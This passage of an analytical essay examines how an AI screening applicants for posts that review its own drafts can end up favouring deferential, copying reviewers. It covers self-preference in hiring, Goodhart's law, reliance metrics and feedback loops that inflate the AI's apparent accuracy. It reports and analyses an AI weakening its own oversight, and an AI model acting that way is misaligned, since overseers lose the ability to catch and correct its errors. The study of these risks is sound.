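where *f*(*y*) is the value of the resulting decision. The Contestant therefore changes an answer only if the cheapest acceptable alternative costs less than being accepted is worth.

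Suppose the benefits agency's AI asks applicants how closely they would check its drafts, and scores each answer from 0 (hardly at all) to 10 (every line). It shortlists people who score 4 or less, because it rates its drafts as reliable and closer checking as a waste of time. Being shortlisted is worth 20 units to every applicant. Each step away from an applicant's true answer subtracts some units, and it subtracts more for people who are more bothered by saying things they don't believe.

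| Candidate | Honest answer | Cost per step | Cost of reaching 4 | What she does | Shortlisted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 3 | 5 | 0 | Answers honestly | Yes |
| Adaptable critic | 7 | 5 | 15 | Changes her answer | Yes |
| Reluctant critic | 7 | 8 | 24 | Answers honestly | No |
| Severe critic | 9 | 5 | 25 | Answers honestly | No |

The two candidates with an honest answer of 7 hold the same view of the AI's drafts, but only the one who minds misrepresenting themselves less gets through. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) examines a version of this game in which manipulation is harder for one group than for another. The groups there could differ in money or schooling, but a difference in scruples would work the same way. Willingness to misrepresent oneself is a bad trait for an agency to select for, since an overseer sometimes has to say what nobody wants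 to hear.

The adaptable critic is harder to judge. She may check every line once she has the post, in which case she adapted to get past a bad rule and the agency has gained a good reviewer. But she may also defer again when a manager wants the files cleared by Friday.

Hardt and colleagues assume that the Contestant knows the rule, whereas real applicants usually have to guess it. A wrong guess can reverse the outcome. If the AI shortlisted people who answered 6 or more, but applicants believed that it shortlisted those who answered 4 or less, the adaptable critic would lower her answer and be rejected, while the reluctant critic would be shortlisted. Adaptation favours the deferential only when the AI rewards deferential answers, or when so many people change their answers that the AI can no longer identify the critics.

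An employer can design its rule to account for gaming. Hardt and colleagues show how to compute a rule that is almost as accurate as any rule can be once people respond to it, under many assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what the rule measures. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. But the method needs at least a rough idea of how hard it is for people to change, as well as examples with known correct labels, which an agency doesn't have if it has never measured which of its reviewers are independent.

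Adjusting for gaming also burdens honest applicants. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people with a true score of at least 50 are qualified, but the assessor raises the passing score to 52 to keep out people who inflate their scores. Those whose true score is 50 or 51 must then inflate theirs as well. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the effort or expense a qualified person needs to get the right result her individual burden. An agency that discounted agreeable answers as probable flattery would place a similar burden on applicants who agreed with the AI because the AI was right.

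### Applications written by an AI

Many applicants now use language models to help adapt their applications. This matters because models tend to rate their own writing above other text, which researchers call self-preference. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for it with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. Several models each read the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries. Without seeing the rest of the résumé, each model then picked whichever it judged stronger, its own summary or the human one.

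After the researchers controlled for measurable qualities of the writing, such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models showed a self-preference of 67 to 82 per cent. This figure is how often a model would pick its own version minus how often it would pick the human one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest, at 82 per cent, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Smaller models showed much less self-preference, and the smallest showed none. In a shorter version of the work from October 2025, Xu and colleagues reported a range of 68 to 92 per cent, so the estimate depends partly on the analysis.

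Better writing doesn't seem to explain all of this. Three of the models still chose their own summaries when human readers had preferred the human-written one, although only 18 people took part in that check. The pattern was weaker and less consistent when models compared their own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 moderately favoured its own summaries over those of two other models, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own.

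Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the AI doing the screening. All ten versions competed for four interviews. The AI-written versions were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

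Two simple measures reduced the bias. When the researchers told the models to ignore who had written the text, self-preference fell from 82 to 61 per cent for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote lowered GPT-4o's figure to 30 per cent and Llama's to 23. Xu and colleagues reported relative reductions of 17 to 63 per cent, though their results include one of 71 per cent. An agency should be cautious about the majority vote, because the two small models can outvote the large one and may be poor judges of anything except who wrote the text.

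These figures are probably inflated, because an evaluator that sees only a short summary has little else to judge by. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) looked at fuller applications, using newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the letters alone, the CVs alone, and the two together, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

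When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most favoured writer scored 0.45 above the evaluators' own averages. When they could also see the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12. Some models still preferred their own letters when they had the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own by 0.22, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no self-preference. So a screening AI need not have this bias, and an employer can test for it before choosing one.

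Pagan and colleagues also measured how often the choice of writing tool changed who made the top half. In the worst pairing, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used a leading commercial model. About two of the stronger candidates would have lost their places anyway through noise in the scoring, and this mismatch nearly doubled the number by displacing another 1.8 on average. Every applicant in the experiment used an AI, so it can't show how someone who writes her own letter would fare against them.

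Most of the preference came from style. When the evaluators read only the letters, they rewarded closeness to the wording of the job advert more than any other feature. Measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the remaining differences in score as knowing which model wrote each letter did.

### Using an AI and relying on it

A bias towards applicants who use the same AI would matter for oversight if those applicants were also more inclined to defer to it. They might be, because someone who has the AI write her application has already relied on it to represent her, and she may trust its work more than a person who writes everything herself would.

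Neither experiment can test this, because the researchers, not the applicants, decided which AI wrote which text. But one of Xu and colleagues' checks suggests that the link is weak. When they asked the models to polish the human summaries instead of writing new ones, most models still favoured their own versions, though usually less strongly. An applicant who thinks the case through herself and uses the AI only to tidy her sentences would therefore get much of the same advantage.

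People also use AI tools without trusting AI. Sakib and colleagues found applicants on Reddit who had a language model write their answers because the interview allowed only one attempt, or because they thought the process was already unfair. Some felt guilty about it. One autistic applicant reported hearing nothing back when writing alone and getting calls after using AI to polish the wording. These people were getting round an AI, which someone who believed whatever it said would not do. Pagan and colleagues note that the choice of tool can also depend on money, because some applicants can't pay for the commercial models.

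Even a strong link between deference and use of the screening AI would have a limited effect in a single round of hiring. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants habitually defer to AI, and 80 per cent of them use the screening AI to write their statements, compared with 50 per cent of other applicants. Suppose also that using it makes an applicant 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist, the top of Xu and colleagues' range. Deferential people would then make up about 33 per cent of the shortlist. If 90 per cent of deferential applicants and 30 per cent of the others used the AI, that share would be about 36 per cent.

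Familiarity with the AI could even be a qualification for reviewing it, because a candidate who has used it every day for a year has seen many of its mistakes. But the style of her cover letter doesn't show whether she learned from those mistakes or stopped noticing them.

A more serious problem arises if the AI supplies the applicant's judgement as well as the prose. Suppose the agency asks applicants to write a page of comments at home criticising a draft decision. If an applicant gives the task to the same AI that the agency uses for screening, the criticism will largely reflect that AI's own assessment of the draft. The screening AI will probably judge the criticism sound and miss the same errors. The applicant will then pass a test of independent review without having reviewed the draft independently. Using another company's AI would help less than it seems to, since the leading models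 share many mistakes.

### Who applies

Candidates can also respond by not applying. If the reluctant critic and the severe critic in the table learn beforehand what the AI selects for, they may decide against it, because neither wants the place enough to do what passing would require. The AI would then interview only the satisfied candidate and the adaptable critic and shortlist both, so anyone reviewing its decisions would see no rejected critics.

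There is good evidence that applicants who can choose between a human interviewer and an AI tend to choose the one they expect to look stronger with. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a study by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used data from an experiment in which some of about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs had this choice. Because applicants chose this way, employers could learn something about them from their choice. In the researchers' model, when employers used this information without applicants knowing, stronger applicants gained and weaker ones lost.

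A candidate for an oversight post who asks for a human interviewer may be wary of AI, and some wariness is useful in somebody whose job is to check an AI. If the agency took her request as a sign that she would be uncomfortable working with the system and marked her down for it, it would be selecting directly against that wariness.

It is less clear whether AI screening drives wary people away. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Human involvement influenced their choices more than any procedural feature did. Yet according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five customer service applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, possibly because it was convenient.

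The two findings may be compatible. The main result of the customer service experiment, reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, was that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer. Humans made the hiring decision whichever interviewer an applicant chose, so people may accept an AI that asks the questions as long as a person weighs the answers. As *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out, the evidence comes from one recruitment provider and mainly entry-level service jobs. People who want careers checking AI systems may feel differently about being interviewed by one.

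The interview format clearly puts people off. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and Ansari, 2025) studied a recruitment platform that required an AI interview, which 75 per cent of the people invited did not complete. The interviews were still useful to employers. Candidates shortlisted with the help of the AI's reports passed a later human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, though with wide margins of error.

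In a hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues, many applicants dropped out of recorded interviews, including some of the most qualified, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish. In a follow-up survey experiment with more than 600 people, respondents expected more competition for jobs with recorded interviews and thought the process was less fair.

Losses on this scale could change the shortlist more than any preference for a writing style. Suppose 100 of the agency's 200 applicants are wary of AI and 100 are comfortable with it, and 80 applicants complete the interview, the same proportion as in Avery and colleagues' recorded format. If 30 of the wary and 50 of the comfortable finish, the wary make up 37.5 per cent of the people the AI scores, down from half. Even if the AI scored every interview perfectly, its shortlist could still include too few wary people.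 These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments recorded whether wary people drop out more often or make better overseers.

### Coaching

The agency might try to prevent adaptation by keeping its scoring rules secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is reliable, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching who gets through. Goergen and colleagues mention classes already on the market that teach people how to get past AI hiring filters. In the Reddit threads that Sakib and colleagues studied, users share keywords and model answers for free.

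Coaches tend to teach whatever worked for the last successful candidate. Some of their likely advice would be sound, such as echoing the job advert, which Pagan and colleagues' results suggest applicants should do. If the advert for a reviewer post asks for someone who "works smoothly with our AI tools", well-coached applicants will all describe themselves that way, including those who plan to question every draft. If coaches hear that the AI likes critics, they can teach applicants to stage disagreement instead.

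When everyone gives the recommended answer, the agency can no longer use the interview to tell applicants apart. That weakens any bias towards deferential people, but it also makes independent people harder to find. An honest statement about what the AI scores might help, since participants in Goergen and colleagues' studies changed their answers once they questioned their assumptions about the algorithm. The statement would have to be true, so the agency must know what its AI rewards.

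Coaching also helps some candidates more than others, because it makes an acceptable answer easier to construct but doesn't make a person more willing to say something she doesn't believe. Suppose a course halves the difficulty of each step for the adaptable critic and the severe critic, from 5 to 2.5. The severe critic's total difficulty in reaching an answer of 4 falls from 25 to 12.5, so she changes her answer and makes the shortlist. The reluctant critic's total stays at 24, because she lacks willingness, not technique. She is now the only one of the four the AI rejects.

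## When trust measures become selection targets

Many of the problems so far arise because the benefits agency has no answer key, so suppose it gets one. It pays specialists to work out the correct decision on 1,000 old claims, then tests every applicant on those claims, with the AI's draft attached to each claim. The screening AI can now use applicants' real performance to calculate a trust metric, meaning any number an employer uses to estimate how far it can trust someone as an overseer.

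Four such measures seem reasonable: how often an applicant overrides the AI, how well her confidence matches her results, how quickly she reviews, and how accurate her decisions are when she works with the AI. An employer can learn something about an ordinary group of reviewers from each measure, but each becomes less informative once the agency picks people for scoring well on it.

### Goodhart's law

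The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In the paper's basic model, a "regulator" has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold on that proxy. Here the agency is the regulator, the trust metric is the proxy, and the goal is a reviewer who catches the AI's errors without stopping many good decisions.

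Regressional Goodhart is the simplest of the four. If a proxy equals the goal plus some error, people with very high scores tend to have both real merit and a large error in their favour. This is a problem for the override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that an applicant reverses. A very low rate is informative, because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. But when correct drafts outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one, the applicants with the highest override rates will mainly be those who most often reject correct drafts.

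Even an override rate that exactly matches the AI's error rate is weak evidence that a reviewer is catching the errors. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a reviewer who reverses 50 gets every case right if she picks the faulty ones, but only 90 per cent right if she picks sound ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such rates with reviews of individual cases, since a high correction rate need not mean good oversight.

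*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It adds that this form of Goodhart seems the easiest to beat, because you can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. Discounting would help the agency predict how good its appointees will be. But if the errors are equally large for everyone, discounting shrinks all the scores in proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agency appoints the same people.

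Someone is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that about 80 per cent of the decisions she calls 80 per cent certain are correct. Overseers can be poorly calibrated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. Among people like these, better calibration probably goes with better checking.

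The link can break at the top of the scale. An applicant who approves every draft and reports 95 per cent confidence each time will be almost perfectly calibrated without knowing which drafts are wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where extreme scores arise under conditions in which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. It is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because data from ordinary reviewers may show no sign of it.

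Review speed can fail as a measure because of something the agency itself does. Suppose its best reviewers are also its fastest, because knowing the rules well makes them quick and accurate. The agency then sends all applicants on a course in fast reviewing before it tests them. Everybody gets faster without learning the rules, so speed no longer identifies the experts. In this causal form of Goodhart's law, an intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal. Slowness is no safer as a target. If the software locks the approve button for ten minutes, reviewers will spend ten minutes on every file whether they read it or not.

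Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Once the agency's applicants know that the job depends on the accuracy of their final decisions, they will look for the easiest way to raise their score. An applicant who is less accurate than the AI can do this just by copying it, without cheating or wishing anyone harm.

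### Why accuracy can favour copying

An applicant who copies the AI on every claim gets 950 of the 1,000 right, while the independent expert, who never copies, gets 900. An AI that ranked them by accuracy would put the copier first, even with a perfect answer key.

In the symbols of the agreement formula (*a* for the AI's accuracy, *h* for the applicant's own and *d* for how often she copies), her final accuracy is

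accuracy = *da* + (1 − *d*)*h* = *h* + *d*(*a* − *h*)

If *a* is greater than *h*, an overseer's accuracy rises steadily the more she copies the AI, and is highest if she always copies it. Overriding the AI based on her own judgement raises her accuracy only if *h* is greater than *a*.

Counting disagreements leads to the same conclusion. The probability that only the applicant is right is *h*(1 − *a*), and the probability that only the AI is right is *a*(1 − *h*). The first is larger only if *h* is greater than *a*. The expert corrects 45 of the AI's errors but spoils 95 correct drafts, a net loss of 50.

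Marking by agreement penalised independence most when the AI was poor, whereas marking by accuracy penalises it most when the AI is good. If the AI is right only 70 per cent of the time, the expert beats the copier by 20 percentage points. An agency that tried out its accuracy test on an old, weak system could therefore find that the same test favours copiers after an upgrade.

Like the agreement formula, this result assumes that the applicant's accuracy and copying don't depend on whether the AI is right. A person who can tell when to override is in a different position. If *c* is her catch rate and *f* her false-alarm rate,

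accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

She beats the AI when *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, her catch rate must be more than 19 times her false-alarm rate.

| Reviewer | AI errors corrected (of 50) | Correct drafts spoiled (of 950) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Independent expert | 45 | 95 | 90.0% |
| Careful reviewer | 35 | 38 | 94.7% |
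| Selective reviewer | 36 | 16 | 97.0% |

Most employers would be glad to have the careful reviewer, who catches 70 per cent of errors. But her catch rate is only 17.5 times her false-alarm rate, so she would judge three fewer claims correctly per 1,000 than the copier. Whether she should rank below the copier depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless objection, and accuracy weights both equally. The selective reviewer, who approves routine drafts and works through the unusual ones herself, scores highest.

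Accuracy can therefore identify excellent overseers, if there are any among the applicants and the test is long enough. On a test of 100 claims, five of which have faulty drafts, the selective reviewer would score no higher than the copier about one time in six.

### How well people know when to override

People seem to find this kind of selectivity hard. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with non-professional experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices of such cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them advice, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model was right 75 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, a person does better than copying the advice only if her catch rate is more than three times her false-alarm rate.

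Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict rejected 43.8 per cent of its wrong advice and 32.2 per cent of its correct advice. They made the right decision 61.8 per cent of the time, and would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with explanations. This group was right 66.9 per cent of the time, but it rejected only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues found that the groups differed almost exactly as they would have if some had agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

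The fall in caught errors between those two groups could be due to chance. A larger comparison between everyone who saw the separate verdicts and everyone who didn't found a statistically significant fall, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. The experiment compared ways of presenting advice, not job applicants, but an employer who looked only at accuracy would have given the higher rating to the group that caught fewer errors.

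Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues explain in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that if the AI is usually right, people who follow it more often become more accurate on average, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. In a later journal version (2025), they add that explanations and similar aids have rarely produced the hoped-for improvement over people or AI working alone.

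The used-car data also show that a short test can easily reward luck. Each participant judged 16 cars, and their accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce. Using a statistical model that allowed for expertise and other background factors, the researchers found almost no stable differences in accuracy between participants. An agency that appointed the top scorers on such a test would mostly be choosing people who had been lucky.

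*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar weakness on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. Participants in one group adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9 per cent of the time. The yes-or-no formulas do not capture this difficulty, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other. A reviewer calculating how much money a claimant should receive may know that a draft is wrong but be unable to correct it.

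### Selection intensity and the lottery

The damage from a flawed score also depends on how strongly the agency selects on it. Selection intensity is how far the average score of the people chosen is above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), taking the top 1 per cent gives an intensity of 2.67, and taking the top 30 per cent gives 1.16.

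Selecting on a score also raises the average of any trait that correlates with it. If the score and the trait are jointly normal, the rise in standard deviations is

rise in trait = correlation × selection intensity

Suppose the score correlates at 0.5 with competence and 0.3 with deference. These figures are invented because no known study has measured these correlations for overseers. The agency could appoint people from the top 1 per cent of scorers, or it could draw lots among the top 30 per cent.

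| Method | Selection intensity | Rise in deference | Rise in competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Lottery among the top 30% | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

A rise of 0.80 standard deviations is large enough that the most deferential tenth of all applicants would make up about 31 per cent of the top 1 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent under the lottery. The lottery gives the score no further weight, so among the agency's top sixty applicants, someone who got there by copying has the same chance of selection as anyone else.

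The lottery gives up more than half of the gain in competence. In this model it doesn't improve the balance between the two traits, because deference rises by three units for every five units of competence wherever the agency sets the threshold. On these figures, a lottery makes sense only if very deferential reviewers do disproportionate harm, or if the assumption of normal distributions is wrong.

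The assumption matters most among the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the true goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. In Manheim and Garrabrant's similar model, people who score above a high threshold are worse than their scores suggest but still better than average.

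Heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, can change that. If the discrepancy follows a power law (one type of heavy-tailed distribution) with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. An exceptional score is then more likely to reflect a large error than great merit, and choosing the highest scorer can be worse than choosing a merely good one. In *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi later dropped the assumption that the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal. Their version may suit oversight better, since people who defer a lot could easily be more or less competent than average.

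A few people can cause similar trouble without any power law. Suppose three of the 200 applicants secretly run the test through the same AI and get the three highest scores. The top 1 per cent is two people, both of whom used the AI. The top 30 per cent is sixty people, so if the agency draws ten of them at random for its shortlist, each of the three has only a one-in-six chance of a place. In this case the lottery would probably improve competence as well as independence.

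### Measures of appropriate reliance

Accuracy combines two abilities, accepting the AI's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Research on appropriate reliance has tried to measure them separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found limited agreement on how to do this. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that the switching rate shows how much people relied on an AI, but not whether they should have.

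Thirteen experiments measured over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and eight measured under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Expressed as rates, over-reliance corresponds to the share of errors a reviewer misses, and under-reliance to her false-alarm rate. These measures can mislead about causes, because a person who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer still counts as over-relying on it.

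Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that avoid this by recording the person's own answer first. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which she switched when her first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which she kept her first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Both leave out cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell in those cases whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

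Suppose the expert first answers the 1,000 claims alone, then sees the AI's drafts and may change her answers. She starts out wrong on 95 claims that the AI gets right, and right on 45 that it gets wrong. They agree on the other 860. The table compares three ways she might respond to the drafts. The last gives the same results as the selective reviewer.

| Measure | Always switches to the AI | Never switches | Switches selectively |
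|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 86% | 94.8% |
| Final accuracy | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 10% | 28% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 10% | 1.7% |
| RAIR | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| RSR | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 68% | 32% | 82% |

Five of the reviewed experiments used the measure in the last row, which counts correct final decisions only where the person and the AI initially disagreed. It favours people who switch selectively, but it still scores those who always copy the AI far above those who always keep their own answer.

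RAIR and RSR make both extremes obvious if the agency looks at them together, but they can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on the features of a case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation at all. Both estimates had wide margins of error. An employer ranking applicants on both measures would have to decide how much each counts, and an AI that gave RAIR most of the weight would again favour deference.

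RSR also leaves out mistakes that a person shares with the AI. Working alone, the expert with shared blind spots answers correctly on only 25 of the 50 claims the AI gets wrong. If she keeps her answer in all 25 cases, her RSR is 100 per cent, but she still misses half of the AI's errors. The measure also needs a long test, since on 100 claims it would typically depend on only four or five answers.

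Applicants can manipulate these measures too. Someone who guesses at first and then adopts all the AI's answers will have a RAIR of 100 per cent, so she will appear to learn readily from good advice. Her RSR would be zero, which is another reason to look at both measures.

Everyday work rarely produces the necessary first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to work around this in research data by comparing people who received the AI's advice with a control group that did not. The comparison estimates how often a group accepts right and wrong advice, but it can't rank the individuals in the group.

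*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) questions the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate when the AI turns out to be right. That definition mixes up a person's beliefs about the AI's general accuracy with her ability to judge a particular case. The paper defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares her results with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. It divides any shortfall into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

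The expert and the AI disagree on 140 claims. If nothing in the files indicates who is right, the rational choice is to follow the AI on all 140, so the appropriate level of reliance is 100 per cent. If the files showed who was right in every disagreement, a rational decision-maker would follow the AI on 95 of the 140, or 68 per cent, and get 995 of the 1,000 claims right.

Discrimination loss comes close to measuring what an overseer contributes, but to calculate it, the agency would have to know how much the files reveal about the AI's mistakes. If the test contains no clues to those mistakes, complete deference counts as ideal under this method, even if the real job will involve errors that a careful person could spot.

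It is also uncertain how well any of these measures would work for hiring. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments relied on novices and many used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. They also found little research on how reliance develops over time, so an employer can't assume an applicant's RSR in a test will predict how she behaves after a year in the job.

### Approval as a stand-in for oversight

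An organisation that measures none of this will still have records of what its reviewers approved. Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval may not mean an action was correct and properly scrutinised. A tired overseer may accept a plan because its reasons read fluently, when an alert one might have examined it and withheld approval. Training on those approvals can push the system towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.

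The argument is about training AI agents, but an agency could make the same mistake about people. If the screening AI treated high approval rates in a previous job as a sign of good judgement, it would favour reviewers who had stopped reading what they approved as much as reviewers who had worked with a very accurate AI.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs, including review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers who disagree less as the work gets more complex, and reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that these measures are subject to Goodhart's law and amount to workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. For example, a reviewer who knows that a future employer will see her average review time has a reason to leave files open while she does something else.

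They also reject the idea that training AI on human preferences will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. In their view, approvals can be part of an oversight system only if someone audits them against independent measures of oversight quality. They propose planting errors in drafts as one such measure, because a reviewer's approval of a draft with a planted error is direct evidence that she missed it.

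## How the bias builds up over successive appointments

One round of biased hiring might add one or two deferential people to the benefits agency's team of five reviewers. That would weaken oversight only a little, but the agency keeps hiring, and how good the AI looks when the next post opens depends partly on what the current reviewers notice.

### How missed errors make the AI look better

Suppose the AI drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The agency records an error whenever a reviewer objects and a specialist confirms the objection. A team of independent experts, who catch 90 per cent of errors, will put 45 on record, while a team of followers, who catch 12 per cent, will put 6 on record. The AI's true accuracy is 95 per cent with either team, but its apparent accuracy, calculated from the agency's records, is 95.5 per cent with the experts and 99.4 per cent with the followers.

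If the agency skips the specialist and counts every objection as an error, the AI's apparent accuracy equals the agreement rate, which is 86 per cent with the experts and 91.8 per cent with the followers. This makes the AI look less accurate than it is, but it still looks better when followers review it.

An experiment found a similar effect when people reviewed an AI's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. They adopted many of the suggestions, and when the researchers used the resulting labels as an answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly.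 Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they were generally more confident. The themes were a matter of judgement, so some suggestions may have improved the labels. The experiment also did not test what happens when an employer selects the reviewers who follow suggestions most.

In the table below, the agency starts with five experts, each reviewing a fifth of the drafts, and replaces one expert with a follower each year. The last column gives the share of an expert's disagreements with the AI that someone who believes the apparent accuracy would expect to be the expert's mistake.

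| Followers among the five | Errors recorded per 1,000 | Apparent accuracy | Expert presumed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 95.5% | 70% |
| 1 | 37 | 96.3% | 74% |
| 2 | 29 | 97.1% | 79% |
| 3 | 22 | 97.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 14 | 98.6% | 89% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.4% | 95% |

The expert's real share of mistakes in these disagreements stays at 68 per cent. To a manager reading the records, though, the AI would seem to improve every year and the objections would seem less and less justified.

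If the screening AI uses these records to estimate its own accuracy, it will trust the next candidates' disagreements less. The change in any one inference is modest. For the strong and weak applicants in the earlier calculation, one disagreement lowers the probability that an applicant is strong from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent if the AI's apparent accuracy is 95.5 per cent, and to about 21 per cent if it is 99.4 per cent.

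The agency's own decisions could matter more. If it believes that its AI makes six errors in 1,000 drafts, it has little reason to pay specialists for an answer key, and without one it will go back to marking applicants by how often they agree with the AI. It will also expect a good reviewer to object to about six drafts in 1,000. An applicant who found all 50 errors and never raised a false alarm would seem to object about eight times as often as they should.

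### How far the loop can go

Repeated hiring alone doesn't make a bias grow. If 36 per cent of the people appointed in each round are deferential, about 36 per cent of the team will be deferential once the agency has replaced everyone, and the share will stay there. It rises further only if the current team influences the next appointment.

Suppose a vacancy has a 36 per cent chance of going to a deferential person when nobody on the team is deferential, and that this chance rises by 4 percentage points for every 10 per cent of the team who are. The deferential share will then level off at 60 per cent on average. If the chance instead rose by 6.4 points or more, the share would keep climbing until the whole team was deferential. These figures are invented, and no known study has measured how strongly one generation of overseers influences the choice of the next.

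Predictive policing is a well-studied example of a feedback loop that runs to an extreme. The software sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime, and the officers add to the record only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day the software draws a ball to decide where to send its one officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour.

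If one district has a crime rate of 10 per cent and the other 11 per cent, the model eventually sends the officer to the second district every time. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting balls and on luck, and no one can ever tell from the records that the districts are the same.

The agency's records have the same flaw, because they reflect how hard somebody looked as well as what was there. But the policing result doesn't prove that the agency's feedback loop would keep amplifying the bias. The agency appoints a few people from a changing pool, and its board may choose them for reasons unrelated to the AI's record.

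### The candidates nobody sees

The agency would struggle to notice its mistake by following up on its appointments, because it can observe how the five people it hired perform but not how the other 195 applicants would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after the paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, which gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

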